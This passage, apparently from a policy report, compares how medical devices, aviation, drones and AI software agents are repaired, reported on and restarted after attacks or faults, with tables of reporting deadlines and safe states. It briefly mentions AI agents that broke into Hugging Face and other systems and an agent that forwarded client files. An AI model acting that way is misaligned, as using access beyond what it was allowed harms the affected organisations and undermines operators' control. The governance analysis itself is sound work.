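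California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company could not resume without the state's approval. This makes driverless cars one of the few AI systems for which someone other than the operator decides whether to restart.

### Medical devices

Some machines, such as pacemakers, can't be made safe by stopping them. In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new software for 465,000 implanted pacemakers made by Abbott, because somebody nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings. The update took about three minutes at a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute. This mode is a certified fallback in its simplest form. It does enough to keep the patient safe, and because it is so simple, it has few ways to fail.

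Abbott expected, based on earlier updates, that 0.003% of the pacemakers would stop working completely, or about 14 if every patient had the update. Another 0.161%, about 750, would return to the old software. The FDA knew of no patient harmed by an attack. If an update that disables the pacemaker is as dangerous as an attack, the update is worthwhile only for a patient whose chance of being attacked exceeds 1 in 33,000. The FDA left the decision to patients and their doctors, which makes sense because a patient who depends on the pacemaker for every heartbeat is in more danger if the update fails.

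In guidance from 2016, the FDA asked medical device manufacturers to tell users about a dangerous vulnerability within 30 days and to fix it within 60. Since 2023, the law has required makers of new connected devices to plan for such fixes and to release the critical ones as soon as possible, outside the normal schedule. The FDA doesn't usually need to review a change that only strengthens security.

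The FDA also has an arrangement for devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its model and the tests each change must pass. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In effect, the regulator pre-authorises a type of fix, much as the drone's owner pre-authorises the hover. Such a plan could cover retraining on cleaned data, which would be needed after several kinds of attack, but it can't cover a repair that nobody foresaw.

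### Reporting deadlines in hours and days

Most of these fields also require operators to report an attack. Two laws that cover reporting are NIS2, the European Union's main law on the security of important services, and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA).

| Rule | The clock starts when the organisation | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Becomes aware of a significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later | Applies through national laws |
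| CIRCIA | Reasonably believes that a covered incident has happened | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet in force |
| Part-IS | Learns of an incident or weakness that threatens aviation safety | 72 hours | Applies |
| US defence contracts | Discovers an incident | 72 hours | In force |
| US stock-market rules | Decides that an incident matters to investors | Four business days | In force |
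| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
| Federal practices of October 2026 | Not applicable | No legal deadline | Voluntary |

CIRCIA may soon be the broadest of the American rules. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, a year after the legal deadline, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The National Law Review expects it to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, but the final text may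 differ (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Defence contractors and listed companies will keep their existing reporting duties alongside CIRCIA (Mondaq, *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*).

The accounting firm is probably too small for CIRCIA or NIS2 to apply. But if it were in the European Union, the forwarded client files would normally count as a personal data breach, which it would have to report within 72 hours under the General Data Protection Regulation. (The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this to 96 hours.) NIS2 covers courier services, so the drone company would have to send a warning within 24 hours if it were a medium-sized business in the EU.

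When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many hours it allows. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public the next day, well within 72 hours. If the 72 hours had started with the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. A rule that counts from "reasonable belief" rewards a company for reaching that belief slowly, because its deadline comes later.

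Very short reporting deadlines have their own drawback. Nobody seems to know what fraction of suspicious events an organisation can confirm as real intrusions within one hour, or within 36, or how reliable the quick answers are. The Belfer study raises both questions. NIS2 sensibly requires a brief warning first and the details later. An AI agent's misbehaviour may take weeks to explain, so the first report should describe what the agent did and leave the cause open.

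The drone would hit the crane 23 hours and 59 minutes before the earliest reporting deadline, so no deadline helps the first victim. Reports can protect other people who run the same drone or the same model, but only if the authority passes the warning on.

### When approval takes too long

The strongest case against copying these fields is that their caution can leave known weaknesses unfixed. A year passed between the first public claims that Abbott's pacemakers were vulnerable and the approval of the new software. It isn't clear how much of that year the FDA's review took, but patients' pacemakers ran the vulnerable version throughout.

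The earlier comparison for trial groups can be applied to an official review. Suppose a manufacturer has 10,000 drones in service, a review takes three months, and attackers hit 0.1% of the unrepaired drones each month. They hit about 30 while everybody waits. If there is a 10% chance that the fix contains a fault that breaks 0.5% of the drones, and the review always finds it, the review saves five on average. It would have to prevent a fault that breaks 6% or so of the fleet,

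$$0.1 \times 6\% \times 10{,}000 = 60,$$

to be clearly worth the wait, and 3% just to break even. Reviewers also miss things. The A320 software had gone through one of the strictest approval systems in any industry before it turned out to be dangerous.

Grounding the drones changes the result, because the attackers then hit none of them and the review only delays parcels. Aviation can be cautious because aircraft can stay on the ground during a review. Pacemakers, power grids and the hospital's referral agent have to keep running. For such systems, regulators have mostly reduced the number of changes that need prior approval, as the FDA and Regulation 156 both do. A rule for AI systems could likewise let operators block a tool or revoke a credential at once, but require outside review for a new model or a return to full service.

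### What carries over to AI systems

The parcel drone is similar enough to an aircraft that engineers can borrow a good deal from aviation. Hovering and landing are recognised safe states, and engineers can build and test a simple controller as a fallback. Remote pilots often need a certificate, but an ordinary one doesn't show that the holder can handle 30 hijacked drones.

Safe states, fallbacks and supervision are less established for software agents than in other safety-critical fields. Revoking an agent's credentials is a reasonable safe state for the accounting firm, but no regulator or industry standard has settled on it. The work then falls to whoever still knows how to do it. Supervising an agent requires no licence, so a firm can give the job to a new trainee.

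A repaired agent is also harder to trust than a repaired aircraft. An A320 that returns to its old software behaves as it did before, and a fix that works on one aircraft should work on every other with the same equipment. Two copies of the same agent can behave differently if their memories and tools differ, so 299 clean runs on one copy are weak evidence about the other. Certification for agents would therefore have to rely more on the predictable controls around the model, such as the mail hold.

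Under the October 2026 practices, the operator's own leadership accepts the risk of restarting an agent, and no independent body has to approve the restart. This seems proportionate for the accounting firm, since an inspector would cost more than most of its incidents. It is harder to defend for a company whose agents have broken into other people's systems, because the people who bear the risk of a bad restart have no say in it. The firms best placed to judge such a restart are often the operator's customers or competitors, so a government would probably have to create an independent body and give it staff who can read the logs.

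| Field | Who classifies the event | Default safe state | Who may authorise an urgent change, and how fast | What the human operator does | Who permits restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Manufacturer and regulator | Parked, or landing under manual control | The regulator, within a day once it understands the danger | Licensed pilots take over | The regulator sets the conditions |
| Nuclear power | The site's operator, with the regulator's criteria | Shut down, with cooling running | The operator at once for safety, while new security measures may need approval | Licensed staff shut down the reactor and keep it cool | The operator after recertification, which the licence may require |
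| Industrial control | The plant's owner | Depends on the process (for a grid, manual operation) | The owner, at once | Staff work the equipment by hand | Usually the owner |
| Road vehicles | Manufacturer and regulator | Stopped away from traffic, with exceptions | The manufacturer, unless the update affects an approved feature | The driver takes over, if there is one | Usually the owner, but a state can suspend driverless permits |
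| Medical devices | Manufacturer and regulator | Basic treatment continues | The manufacturer, often without prior review and within 60 days under the 2016 guidance | A doctor weighs the risks with the patient | The doctor or hospital |
| AI-enabled drones | The company, or the drone itself in the first seconds | Hovering, then landing at a stored site | The drone for a hover, the company or manufacturer for software | A supervisor watches many aircraft and lands some of them | A director of the company |
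| Software agents | The firm, often with help from the model's provider | No credentials, with staff doing the work | The firm within minutes for tools and credentials, the provider for the model | An employee without a licence stops the agent and checks its work | The firm itself |
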